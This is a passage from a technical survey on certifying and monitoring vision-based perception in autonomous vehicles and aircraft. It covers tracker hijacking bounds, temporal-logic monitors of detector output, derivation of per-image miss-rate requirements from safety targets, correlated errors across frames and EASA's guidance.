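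A hijack that takes three frames would therefore be over before the system reacted. But the mismatch would last, because the false track would no longer be on the car. If the check worked as well on traffic as on household objects, it could end the false track after 0.3 to 0.6 seconds instead of two. At 25 metres a second, the vehicle would still travel 7.5 to 15 metres in that time.

Such checks matter more for newer trackers that use their own earlier outputs as memory. In *When Trackers Fail*, Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) describe how SAM3, a model that outlines and follows objects in video, can store a wrong outline and then use it for later frames. They added one model that checks the track and another that finds the object again, which raised accuracy on two benchmarks by 1.2 and 2.7 points out of 100. One reason for the modest gain may be that the check runs only at selected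 moments and is skipped when SAM3's confidence is high, so a confident mistake can stay in memory.

### What a certificate for each frame would have to bound

A hijacked frame can meet the requirement in the 2026 competition's object-detection benchmark, because the detector still outputs a box for a car, but in the wrong place. To support a guarantee about a track, a certificate has to bound the box's position as well as prove that the box is present.

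The simplified filter gives an idea of how tight the bound must be. Suppose a verifier proves that in every frame, under every allowed change, the detector outputs one box for the car, within δ (delta) pixels of the correct place, and no other box nearby. An error in one frame shifts the next predicted position by 0.7 times the error, the one after by 0.41 times, then by 0.18 times, and so on. The sizes of all these effects add up to about 1.7, so the prediction can never be wrong by more than 1.7δ. The next box may be wrong by δ in the opposite direction, which makes the largest possible gap 2.7δ. The tracker keeps matching the car as long as this gap stays within the 20-pixel limit:

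2.7 × δ ≤ 20, so δ can be at most 7.4 pixels.

For a box 40 pixels wide, this corresponds to an overlap score of about 0.69 with the correct box. A certificate for a score of 0.5, a common threshold for detectors, would be too weak because it would allow errors of 13 pixels.

A tracker can keep the match and still estimate the wrong speed. The effects of a one-pixel error on the estimated speed add up to about 0.56 pixels a frame, so errors of 7.4 pixels in the worst possible order could throw the estimate off by about 4 pixels a frame, as much as the hijack did. To keep the speed error below half a pixel a frame, δ would have to be under 0.9 pixels.

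The same calculation can allow for missed detections. With δ = 2, a match is still certain after a gap of up to 13 frames if the car keeps a steady course. The tracker would keep the track for 60 frames, but a match would not be guaranteed after the first 13.

A proof for a real tracker would also have to handle changing gains, boxes that grow as the car gets closer, and drivers who brake. A certificate for slight changes to every pixel does not cover Jia and colleagues' attack, which changes a small area of the image heavily. Accurate boxes alone do not prevent identity swaps, so a proof that rules them out also needs an assumption about how abruptly people move when they are close together.

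Proofs about position are possible in some settings. Luo and Liu's method for parked aircraft jointly bounds the errors of 23 landmark points. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a filter for landing aircraft that uses a physical model of how the runway appears in the image. The filter computes the possible aircraft positions, checks an unverified network's estimate against them, and outputs a position with a proven error bound.

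*TrajRS* (2026) addresses the step after tracking by certifying predictions of where pedestrians will walk. The method adds random noise to the recorded positions many times and uses the spread of predictions to calculate how much those positions could change before the guarantee no longer holds. A proven limit on a tracker's position error could, in principle, be compared with that margin. The guarantee would not cover an identity swap between two people whose past positions differed by more than the margin.

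*Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) examined a system that uses neural networks and Kalman filters to track vehicles from aerial images. It used a program to search for inputs that make the networks fail, then observed the effect on the whole system. The other components absorbed some of the failures, but the system also showed uncertainty that analysis of the networks alone could not determine. These are test results rather than a proof, but they agree with the attacks on trackers. A verifier that covers only the detector can flag failures that the tracker would absorb, and it can miss errors that arise in matching.

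## Checking driving video against temporal logic

The two rules that the Tempe recording broke are in plain English, so a programmer must still decide details such as how far an object must shift between frames to count as moving. A requirement written in temporal logic has exactly one meaning. A monitor is a program that checks whether one observed sequence of outputs satisfies such a requirement.

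### Writing a requirement on a stream

Three operators refer to time:

- □ φ ("always φ") holds if φ is true in the current frame and in every later one.
- ◇ φ ("eventually φ") holds if φ is true in the current frame or in at least one later one.
- ○ φ ("next φ") holds if φ is true in the following frame.

If d stands for "the detector outputs a car", then □(d → ○d) means that a car, once detected, stays detected. The last frame of a recording needs a special case, because it has no following frame.

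These operators are enough for a fixed set of signals, such as a car's speed and steering angle, but a camera's output may contain three objects in one frame and five in the next. *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) to handle this. Its quantifiers range over the objects in the current frame, so ∀a means "for every object a in the frame" and ∃a means "for at least one object a in the frame". Its freeze operator stores the current frame under a name such as x, so that a later part of the formula can compare an object's new label with its label in frame x.

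The notation grew into Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, present with the Tempe crash as motivation. One of their requirements is that a system must give every new object a label within a second and must not change it until the object disappears. For objects that already have a label, the requirement comes down to this formula (with shorter variable names than in the original):

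□ ∀a@x. □ ∀b. ((F − x ≥ 1 ∧ b = a) → C(b) = C(a))

From left to right, the symbols mean:

- **□** In every frame of the recording,
- **∀a@x** for every object a in that frame, whose number the formula stores as x,
- **□** in that frame and every later one,
- **∀b** for every object b there,
- **F − x ≥ 1** if at least one frame has passed since x (F is the number of the frame that b is in),
- **∧ b = a** and b has the same identity number as a,
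- **→ C(b) = C(a)** then b's label must equal the label that a had in frame x.

### A flickering cyclist, checked by hand

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried their formulas on six frames from KITTI, a collection of driving video from Karlsruhe in Germany. A detector called SqueezeDet supplied the boxes and labels. The first five frames contain these outputs for object 2, a cyclist:

| Frame | Time (seconds) | Label | Confidence | Later frames with a different label |
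|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | Cyclist | 0.75 | 2 and 4 |
| 1 | 0.04 | Cyclist | 0.57 | 2 and 4 |
| 2 | 0.08 | Pedestrian | 0.65 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.12 | Cyclist | 0.59 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.16 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | None |

The outer "always" takes each frame in turn as x and is true only if the inner "always" is true for every x. For x = 0, the stored label is "cyclist". Frame 1 matches it but frame 2 does not, so the inner "always" is false, which makes the whole formula false. The inner "always" is also false for x = 1, 2 and 3, and is true for x = 4 only because the trace ends there.

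Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that engineers who find this too strict could require the right label in at least four of every five frames. The trace fails that version too, since it has the right label in only three of five.

Between frames 1 and 2, the two boxes for object 2 have an overlap score of 0.76, so the detector did give the same box a new label. In frame 4, the box numbered 2 is only half as wide as the previous one, and their overlap score is 0.43. It has a much higher overlap score, 0.82, with a narrower box from frame 3, which lay inside the cyclist's box. The detector had labelled that narrower box a pedestrian, and its identity number was 3. The last change of label is therefore a mix-up of identities. The researchers assigned the numbers by hand, and they note that some objects are not tracked correctly.

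Such mix-ups can also let a recording pass a requirement that was never tested. Under another rule in the same work, an object that disappears at the right of the image may reappear only from the right during the next second. In these frames a pedestrian moves right, from pixel 861 to pixel 938, and then disappears, so the rule should apply. But the pedestrian's identity number changes from 4 to 3 to 5, so the monitor never finds a single object that moves right and then disappears. The rule is never triggered, and the recording passes. A monitor should therefore report how often a rule's condition was met as well as the verdict.

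One remedy is to link objects by position. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show how to replace "b = a" with the condition that b's box overlaps the box that a had in frame x. This works only if the frame rate is high enough for an object's successive boxes to overlap. The formula also becomes more complex and takes more computation to check.

### Scores, and what the detectors got wrong

The "quality" in TQTL's name refers to a score that replaces true and false. A comparison of labels scores plus or minus infinity. A comparison with a threshold scores the signed distance to the threshold, so a confidence of 0.57 against a minimum of 0.6 scores −0.03. "And" and "always" take the lowest score of their parts, "or" and "eventually" take the highest, and "not" reverses the sign. A recording satisfies the formula if the final score is above zero.

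*Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fainekos, Amor and colleagues, 2020), a patent application by TQTL's inventors, gives the example of a rule that if the detector labels an object a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must label the same object a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 in each of the next five frames. On the trace above, the confidence of 0.75 in frame 0 triggers the rule, and the wrong label in frame 2 breaks it. The total score is still only −0.05, because the rule would not have applied if the first confidence had been 0.05 lower. The score measures the distance to the nearest threshold, which can be small even when the error is serious.

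When Fainekos and colleagues ran this rule on SqueezeDet's output for a KITTI recording of a cyclist, the output failed because frames 84 and 85 had a pedestrian box where the cyclist box should have been. They then relaxed the rule to accept a pedestrian with confidence above 0.6 whose box centre was within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position, and the output passed. They say the relaxed rule is suitable if the software that predicts movement can tolerate a change of label. Uber's software in Tempe could not, so the danger of such a flicker depends on the car's software. CPS-VO's *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a summary of a research project on these logics, includes among its motivating questions how many frames a wrong label may last.

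In 2019, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues used TQTL to compare two object detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO, in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of them worked, the most common violations were missed and mislabelled objects, and phantom objects were also common. In one case, one detector labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian because the bicycle's tyre looked like a thin vertical line from behind.

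The comparison needed no human labels, which are slow and costly to produce. But like any comparison between frames, it misses an error that is the same in every frame. If SqueezeDet had labelled the cyclist a pedestrian in all five frames of the trace, the formula against changing labels would have held, even though the detector would have been wrong five times instead of twice.

### Adding regions and overlap

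TQTL can refer to an object's label, confidence and distance from another object, but it has no operators for regions of the image. STPL treats each bounding box as a set of points and adds operators for intersection, union and area. It can therefore express that an object must not "teleport", for instance by requiring its box to overlap its first position by at least 10% over the next three frames.

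The logic can also express the rule that if an object detected with high confidence disappears away from the edges of the image, another object must be covering it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied this rule to KITTI's annotations, which human labellers made and other researchers treat as correct. They found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the monitor picked out three frames in under two seconds. Labelling mistakes can make a detector appear wrong when it is right, and a monitor can help find them before the labels are used for testing.

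This expressive power makes checking slower. The monitor must try every combination of objects for the variables in a formula, so five objects and three variables give 5³ = 125 combinations. In the worst case, the time also grows with the square of the recording's length, and it can grow much faster for formulas that refer back to several frozen frames at once. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted form of the logic that avoids this faster growth.

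### Monitoring while the car drives

The methods described so far check a finished recording. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) instead monitors a stream one frame at a time. It keeps only the frames that a formula can refer to, so a rule about the previous frame needs very little memory. For a rule about the next five frames, the monitor must wait five frames to confirm that the rule holds, but it may detect a violation sooner. On an endless stream, a monitor can detect a violation of a rule that must "always" hold, but it can't confirm that the rule holds.

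They connected PerceMon to CARLA, a driving simulator, with YOLO as the detector and DeepSORT as the tracker. In one scenario a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset, and in the other a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps out. They monitored two requirements:

- **Consistent detection.** If an object has confidence above 0.8 and is away from the edges of the image, it must also have been in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7.
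- **Smooth movement.** An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30% of its area.

With an average of two objects in the image, each of the two checks took about 7 microseconds per frame. With five objects they took 14 and 23 microseconds, and with ten they took 540 and 630. Even the slowest check used less than 2% of the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second. It is harder to judge whether the checks would keep up on a busy street, because doubling the number of objects from five to ten multiplied the time by 27 to 39, while the number of pairs of objects only roughly quadruples. Even if the time grew only with the number of pairs beyond ten objects, 50 objects would take about 16 milliseconds, or half the interval between frames.

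The experiment measured speed but did not report how many failures the monitor caught or how often it raised a false alarm. Even a perfect detector would break the rule on consistent detection when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, because the pedestrian appears in the middle of the image without having been in the previous frame. The rule also only checks objects in the current frame against earlier frames, so the monitor has nothing to check if an object vanishes for good.

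The second formula contains an error as printed. It requires the previous frame to contain some object b such that, *if* b has the same identity as the current object, their boxes overlap. Any object with a different identity meets that condition, so the formula is satisfied whenever the previous frame contains one. It should require that b has the same identity *and* that the boxes overlap.

### Detector output or tracker output

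Formulas with "b = a" need identity numbers, which normally come from a tracker. This is a reason to run the monitor on the tracker's output, but the tracker's smoothing can then hide the flicker that the monitor is meant to find. Suppose a tracker reports the most common label from the last five frames. For the trace above, it would report "cyclist" in every frame, so the formula against changing labels would hold even though it fails on the detector's output.

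Both verdicts are correct. The tracker masked the detector's errors, so the software that predicts movement receives a steady label. But the detector was wrong in two frames out of five, and one more wrong label in the next frame would change the vote to "pedestrian". An engineer who monitors only the tracker would not see how close the vote was.

A hijacked track can also look smooth. In the simplified filter from the discussion of tracker attacks, the false track moved 4 pixels a frame with a box 40 pixels wide, so the box overlaps its previous position by 90%, well above PerceMon's minimum of 30%. Checking the tracker's output against the detector's would work better, for example with a rule that every track must overlap a detection at least once every ten frames.

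Such a rule needs an exception for objects that are out of view. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe a recording in which the annotations keep a box for a car while another car hides it from the cameras and the lidar. They wrote a formula that flags such boxes as errors, but they add that a tracker should perhaps keep them.

### What a solver proves about a video

A monitor checks whether one sequence of outputs satisfies the formula. Even if a recording passes, the same drive with slightly brighter frames might fail. Let S be the perturbation set for the whole recording, and let out(z) be the system's outputs for a perturbed recording z. A verifier has to prove that out(z) satisfies the formula for every z in S.

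A tool can use a formal solver and still be a monitor in this sense. Munir, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *ObjectAlign*, present a system that finds and repairs flicker in videos altered by AI editing software. For each pair of neighbouring frames, a network turns the image of the main object into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold, then checks this condition:

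|eⱼ(frame i) − eⱼ(frame i + 1)| ≤ ε for every position j in the list.

It checks the background in the same way. Both frames are given, so every value in the condition is a known number. If the two values at some position are 0.31 and 0.34 and ε is 0.05, the solver only has to confirm that 0.03 is less than 0.05. This proves only that these two lists differ by at most ε at every position. Munir and colleagues describe the result as a provable guarantee that the object's identity does not drift, but whether similar lists mean the same object depends on the network. The proof also covers no altered version of either frame. To cover a perturbation set, the solver would have to treat the pixels as unknowns within stated limits and analyze the network that computes the embedding.

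ObjectAlign also calculates the probability that the video satisfies a temporal formula based on the text prompt. This check again concerns one given video.

The solver's condition may still be useful as a test. In 35 edited videos, it flagged 16.6% of frames, while a single similarity score between whole-frame embeddings flagged 7.1%. These figures do not measure how many of the flagged frames were really inconsistent.

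### From output bounds to a proof

Bound propagation offers a way to move from monitoring to proof. It gives a range for each score in every frame, and these ranges determine whether each basic statement in the formula is true, false or unknown. For example, "the confidence is above 0.6" is true if the range is 0.65 to 0.80, false if it is 0.30 to 0.50, and unknown if it is 0.55 to 0.80.

An "and" is false if any part is false, true if all parts are true, and otherwise unknown. An "or" is true if any part is true, false if all parts are false, and otherwise unknown. Over a finite recording, "always" is a long "and", and "eventually" is a long "or". If the formula comes out true, every perturbed recording satisfies it, and if it comes out false, every one violates it. An unknown result establishes neither, as with a single image.

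Take five frames with these invented ranges:

| Frame | Cyclist score | Pedestrian score | "The label is cyclist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.20 | True |
| 1 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.20 to 0.35 | True |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.60 | Unknown |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.35 | True |
| 4 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.15 to 0.30 | True |

Frame 2 has no certificate, so the result for the requirement that the label is always "cyclist" is unknown. The requirement that at least four labels in five are correct is still proved, whatever label frame 2 gets. A temporal requirement that tolerates isolated errors can therefore be certified even when one of the frames is not.

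Computing a separate range for each frame also loses the relation between frames. Suppose a smudge on the lens changes the labels in either both of two neighbouring frames or neither, so that the labels always agree. The verifier can prove this agreement only by bounding the two frames together.

Detectors add a further difficulty, because a perturbation can make a box appear or disappear. The verifier then cannot determine which objects ∀ and ∃ range over. It may also be unable to determine which identity number the tracker would give each box. A proof would first have to establish that certain boxes exist, and match, in every perturbed recording.

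Research on control systems has gone further in checking temporal logic over sets. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes reachability analysis, which approximates the set of all states a system can reach, including when a neural network controls it. Early versions often produced sets that were far too large, and later tools tightened them by approximating the network better. *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis* (2026) combines reachability analysis with temporal formulas. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites versions of the logic that use intervals or four truth values, which suit incomplete information. These methods typically track a fixed number of state variables, such as position and speed. To apply them to a detector's output,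 a verifier would still have to handle boxes that appear in only some of the perturbed recordings.

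## From a safety target to an error rate per image

A requirement that four labels in five be correct allows mistakes in single frames. Engineers still have to decide how many mistakes the network may make, and in aviation that number should follow from how often the whole system may fail. The calculation is short if errors in different frames are independent, but assuming independence when they are not can make the result wrong by a factor of several hundred.

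### Three detections in five frames

Suppose a system reports an object when the detector has found it in at least three of five frames, and the detector misses the object in 10% of frames. The system then fails if the detector misses the object in three, four or five of the frames. There are ten ways to choose three frames out of five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five. If misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

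10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086

A 10% miss rate per frame becomes a failure rate of about 0.9% per group of five frames. But if the detector either finds the object in all five or misses it in all five, the failure rate stays at 10%.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If the detector outputs a box for a non-existent object in 5% of frames, independently of the other frames, the system makes a false report in about 0.12% of groups. The table shows the results for other thresholds.

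| Detections required in five frames | Real object not reported | False report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.00003% |

If all five frames always agree, every row would read 10% and 5%, and changing the threshold would make no difference.

Even a rate of 0.12% per group of five frames would produce a false report about every 2.4 minutes, because video at 30 frames a second contains six separate groups every second.

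### A warning system for taxiing aircraft

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the opposite direction, deriving a permitted miss rate per image from a permitted failure rate for the system. Pai adapts an example from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A camera films the ground ahead of a taxiing aircraft, and a convolutional network looks for No Entry signs. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. The full system can also brake, but Pai considers only the warning.

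The derivation has five steps:

1. **Severity.** The pilots are also looking out for signs, so a failed warning counts as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows failures of this severity at an average rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. **The network's share.** The earlier safety assessment allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this to allow for an average of two signs per flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000 taxi operations.
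3. **The number of images.** The system decides on the basis of 12 images.
4. **The threshold.** If misses are independent, the target allows a miss rate per image of about 8% when the system requires seven detections, 12.4% when it requires six and 17% when it requires five.
5. **The requirement.** Pai chooses six detections in any order and a miss rate of at most 10%, which leaves a margin below the 12.4% limit.

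With these values, the probability of seven or more misses in 12 images is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of Pai's target. Dmitriev and colleagues had required five detections and allowed a miss rate of 19%, based on an approximation that Pai criticises. If misses are independent, those requirements give a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, the system has only about 1.2 seconds to collect the 12 images. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres. Since the system must work from at most 85 metres away, about 19 metres remain for collecting the images.

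Pai also sets a tolerable miss ratio, which is the share of the 12 images in which the network may miss the sign. It equals the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12:

(1.2 + 1.04) / 12 ≈ 0.187

Three misses in 12 images exceed this ratio. A network that misses each image independently with a probability of exactly 10% would exceed it in about 11% of approaches to a sign, so the ratio is too strict as a limit on every approach. It could still serve as an early warning, because the system confirms the sign even with up to six misses.

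The last part of the derivation gives the number of test images. Pai wants the measured miss rate to be within 0.012 of the true one, half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its true value, then requires:

ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393 independent images.

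Pai assumes that the camera works normally, that no data are corrupted and that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign. The derivation also omits false detections, which Pai acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic. The assumption that most affects the numbers is that the 12 images are independent, and Pai states that they are not.

### Why neighbouring frames fail together

A trained network of this kind is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. Pai explains that a miss rate of 10% therefore describes how often the camera supplies an image that the network gets wrong. Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light from similar distances. If the network fails on one of them because of low sun or an unfamiliar type of sign, it will probably fail on others too.

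*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) makes the same point about road vehicles, and says that detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. It proposes that a tracker estimate how detectable each object is and store this with the object's position. A missed frame would then be weak evidence that a hard-to-detect object had gone, but stronger evidence that an object had gone if the detector had been finding it steadily.

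Whether errors are independent also depends on their cause. In *The missing link* (2021), a safety analysis for automated driving, a detector repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car, so the automated vehicle misestimates the car's speed and makes a dangerous left turn. The analysis treats the errors as independent if rain or snow causes them, but not if the car's reflective surface does, since the surface is the same in every frame. Even errors caused by rain are independent only for a given intensity of rain, because a downpour raises the error rate in all the frames at once.

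Some errors do occur in isolated frames. According to *Failing to Learn* (2017), detectors often fail to find an object consistently from one frame to the next, even with little motion. A three-in-five rule handles such misses well.

### Measuring the dependence

One simple measure compares the overall miss rate with the miss rate in frames that directly follow a miss. Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of all frames but in 70% of frames that follow a miss. The correlation between neighbouring frames is then:

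(0.7 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.67

A value of 0 would mean no correlation, and 1 would mean that neighbouring frames always agree. Engineers can calculate the correlation for frames two, three or more apart in the same way. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives a formula that turns these values into an effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would be equally informative:

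effective n = n / (1 + 2 × the sum of ρ(h) × (1 − h/n) for h = 1 to n − 1)

Here ρ(h) is the correlation between images h frames apart. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each extra frame (0.67, 0.44, 0.30 and so on), 1,000 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. Pai's 12 images would be equivalent to about three.

The next table shows the effect on failure rates. In every column, the detector misses the object in 10% of frames overall. The middle column assumes that the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame.

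| Failure | Independent misses | 70% chance of a miss after a miss | All frames alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 detections in 5 frames | 0.9% | 8.1% | 10% |
| Fewer than 6 detections in 12 frames | 0.005% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 14 misses in a row | 10⁻¹²% | 0.1% | 10% |

In the middle row, which uses Pai's threshold, the detector meets the 10% requirement exactly, but the failure rate of 3.6% is about 180 times the target of 0.02%. Moving to the longer window, from three in five to six in 12, cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 170 if misses are independent, but only by a little more than half if they are dependent.

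The last row comes from an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent, 14 in a row would be too unlikely to need planning for. With the dependence in the middle column, any given stretch of 14 frames has about a one in 1,000 chance of being all misses.

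The length of the gaps between detections can therefore matter more than the average miss rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested this in simulated driving behind another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. These results depend on the simulated speeds and distances, but they suggest that a requirement should limit the length of gaps as well as the average miss rate.

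### What a test has to count

Pai defends the independence assumption by arguing that it is used only to set the requirements. Engineers would then have to verify the finished system with realistic, dependent images, for which they could not use the same formula. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction" and represent the tolerable worst case.

The first argument is reasonable, because one of the requirements is the safety target itself. A test on whole sequences would reveal a system that misses too many signs, whatever its miss rate per image. The second argument is hard to accept, because the requirements meet the target by construction only if the misses are independent. If the network always misses a sign in all 12 images or in none, a 10% miss rate per image means it misses one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. The 10% figure is a useful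 goal for designers, but meeting it does not show that the system is safe.

To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, engineers would need to test it on about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a failure. 26,393 images correspond to about 2,200 approaches with 12 images each. Even if the system confirmed the sign in all of them, the true failure rate could be nearly seven times the target.

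Those 26,393 images would also not be independent if they came from the same approaches. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces that many images in under 15 minutes, possibly of only a few signs. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) describes the same problem in fluid simulations, where treating dependent values as independent makes results look more certain than they are. In a test of sign detection, counting separate signs, airports and weather conditions is safer than counting frames.

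Another way to reduce the failure rate is to combine separate channels instead of successive frames. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) study obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. They use the network's internal structure to divide the possible images into classes, then design statistical tests that cover these classes. The tests estimate the probability that the network misclassifies an image and give an upper confidence limit for that probability.

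Peleska and colleagues propose a system of three modules with two channels each. The system accepts a result only if all three modules agree, and otherwise falls back to a safe state. They calculate that it could achieve a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour with cameras alone, for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h.

This calculation also assumes that the channels fail independently. If each of three modules missed 1% of obstacles independently, all three would miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But fog could affect every camera at once, and networks trained on similar images may all fail to recognise the same unusual obstacle. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding other types of sensor to reduce the hazard rate further. Radar, for instance, shares fewer causes of failure with a camera than a second camera does.

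### From one frame to a minute

Small error rates per frame add up quickly over a stream. If a detector is correct in 99.9% of frames and its errors are independent, the probability of an error-free minute at 30 frames a second is:

0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.17

Dependence between frames raises this figure. An error rate of 0.1% means an average of 1.8 wrong frames a minute. If errors always come in runs of 18 frames, a run occurs once every ten minutes on average, and about 90% of minutes contain no error. But each run lasts 0.6 seconds, long enough for the three-in-five rule to fail. Dependence therefore makes both error-free minutes and failed confirmations more likely.

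For strict targets, a useful bound is that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the individual frames, whether or not errors are independent. An error rate of at most 0.01 / 1,800, or one wrong frame in 180,000, therefore guarantees at least a 99% chance that a minute of 1,800 frames is error-free. Assuming independence would barely change this number. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is useless because the sum is 1.8, and a probability can't exceed 1.

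Certificates of local robustness do not weaken in this way. If every frame in a minute of video has one, all 1,800 outputs are correct under every allowed change. But certifying every frame is difficult. A verifier that certifies 99.9% of frames would still leave at least one frame uncertified in most minutes if the uncertified frames were spread at random.

### What EASA and Daedalean say about filters

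The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined these issues in a 2020–2021 project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software. Their joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), uses a system that detects other aircraft by camera as its main example. It recommends limiting the network to single images and leaving everything that depends on time to conventional filters and trackers, because designers should confine functions that are hard to guarantee to the smallest possible part of a system. The report contrasts this with "end-to-end" designs, in which a network might control an aircraft's rudder directly from camera images.

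In this design, the filter treats the network as an imperfect sensor. Tests can show that the network's average error is small, but most filters need stronger assumptions. A Kalman filter assumes, as it does in a tracker, that the errors average zero and have a known spread. Cima and colleagues also list the assumption that errors in different frames are uncorrelated with each other and with the filter's other sources of uncertainty. If the errors don't follow a bell curve, the Kalman filter is still the best linear estimator, though a nonlinear one may do better.

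Cima and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a large error in a frame. The image may fall on an isolated weak spot, where changing a single pixel might be enough to correct the output, and the next frame is then no more likely than usual to be wrong. Alternatively, the aircraft may be in conditions that were rare in the training data or that make the task harder. The next frame is then more likely to be wrong as well, and the filter receives a run of large errors.

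A filter can smooth out isolated errors, but averaging more frames does little to reduce errors that the frames share. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 frames reduces the typical error by only 29%, compared with 90% for independent errors. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset. Cima and colleagues also mention estimating the network's uncertainty by treating successive images as repeated measurements of the same thing. That estimate would be too low whenever the frames share an error, because they would agree despite being wrong.

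They therefore call for methods to check that runs of large errors do not occur, for example by measuring the average error separately for different operating conditions. Suppose that, in Pai's warning system, 1% of signs are badly lit and the network misses them in 60% of images, while its overall miss rate is still 10%. Even if misses are otherwise independent, the system fails to confirm about 0.67% of signs, which is 33 times the target, and nearly all of these signs are badly lit. Measuring the miss rate separately for badly lit signs would reveal this problem, which the overall rate does not show.

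A network that processes single images is easier to specify and verify, and existing verifiers work best on such networks. But the safety of the whole system then depends on assumptions about how errors relate over time. The report describes what engineers should check, but not how much correlation a given filter can tolerate.

### The agency's guidance so far

CoDANN II is a research report and explicitly not binding advice. EASA is still developing its own guidance. EASA (2026) lists Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper, published in March 2024, as guidance for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Pai notes that Issue 2 does not clarify how to derive a network's performance requirements from a safety target. The braking example addresses this gap. Pai's work has also informed two industry committees that are drafting standards, but they had not yet published their results.

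In June 2026 the agency released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The proposal adds further AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, and covers advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The target in Pai's example is as lenient as one failure in 5,000 because the pilots are the main safeguard. A system without pilots would presumably have to meet a much stricter target.

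Formal rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

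## Video classifiers and optical flow: measuring the largest safe change

EASA and Daedalean advise designers to leave everything that depends on time to conventional filters. But in a video classifier, the network itself combines the frames of a clip into one label.

In 2019, Min Wu and Marta Kwiatkowska of the University of Oxford posted *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, the first formal treatment of such classifiers. It appeared at a conference the following year. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), describes the method more fully and reports that no other public work offered robustness guarantees for video at the time.

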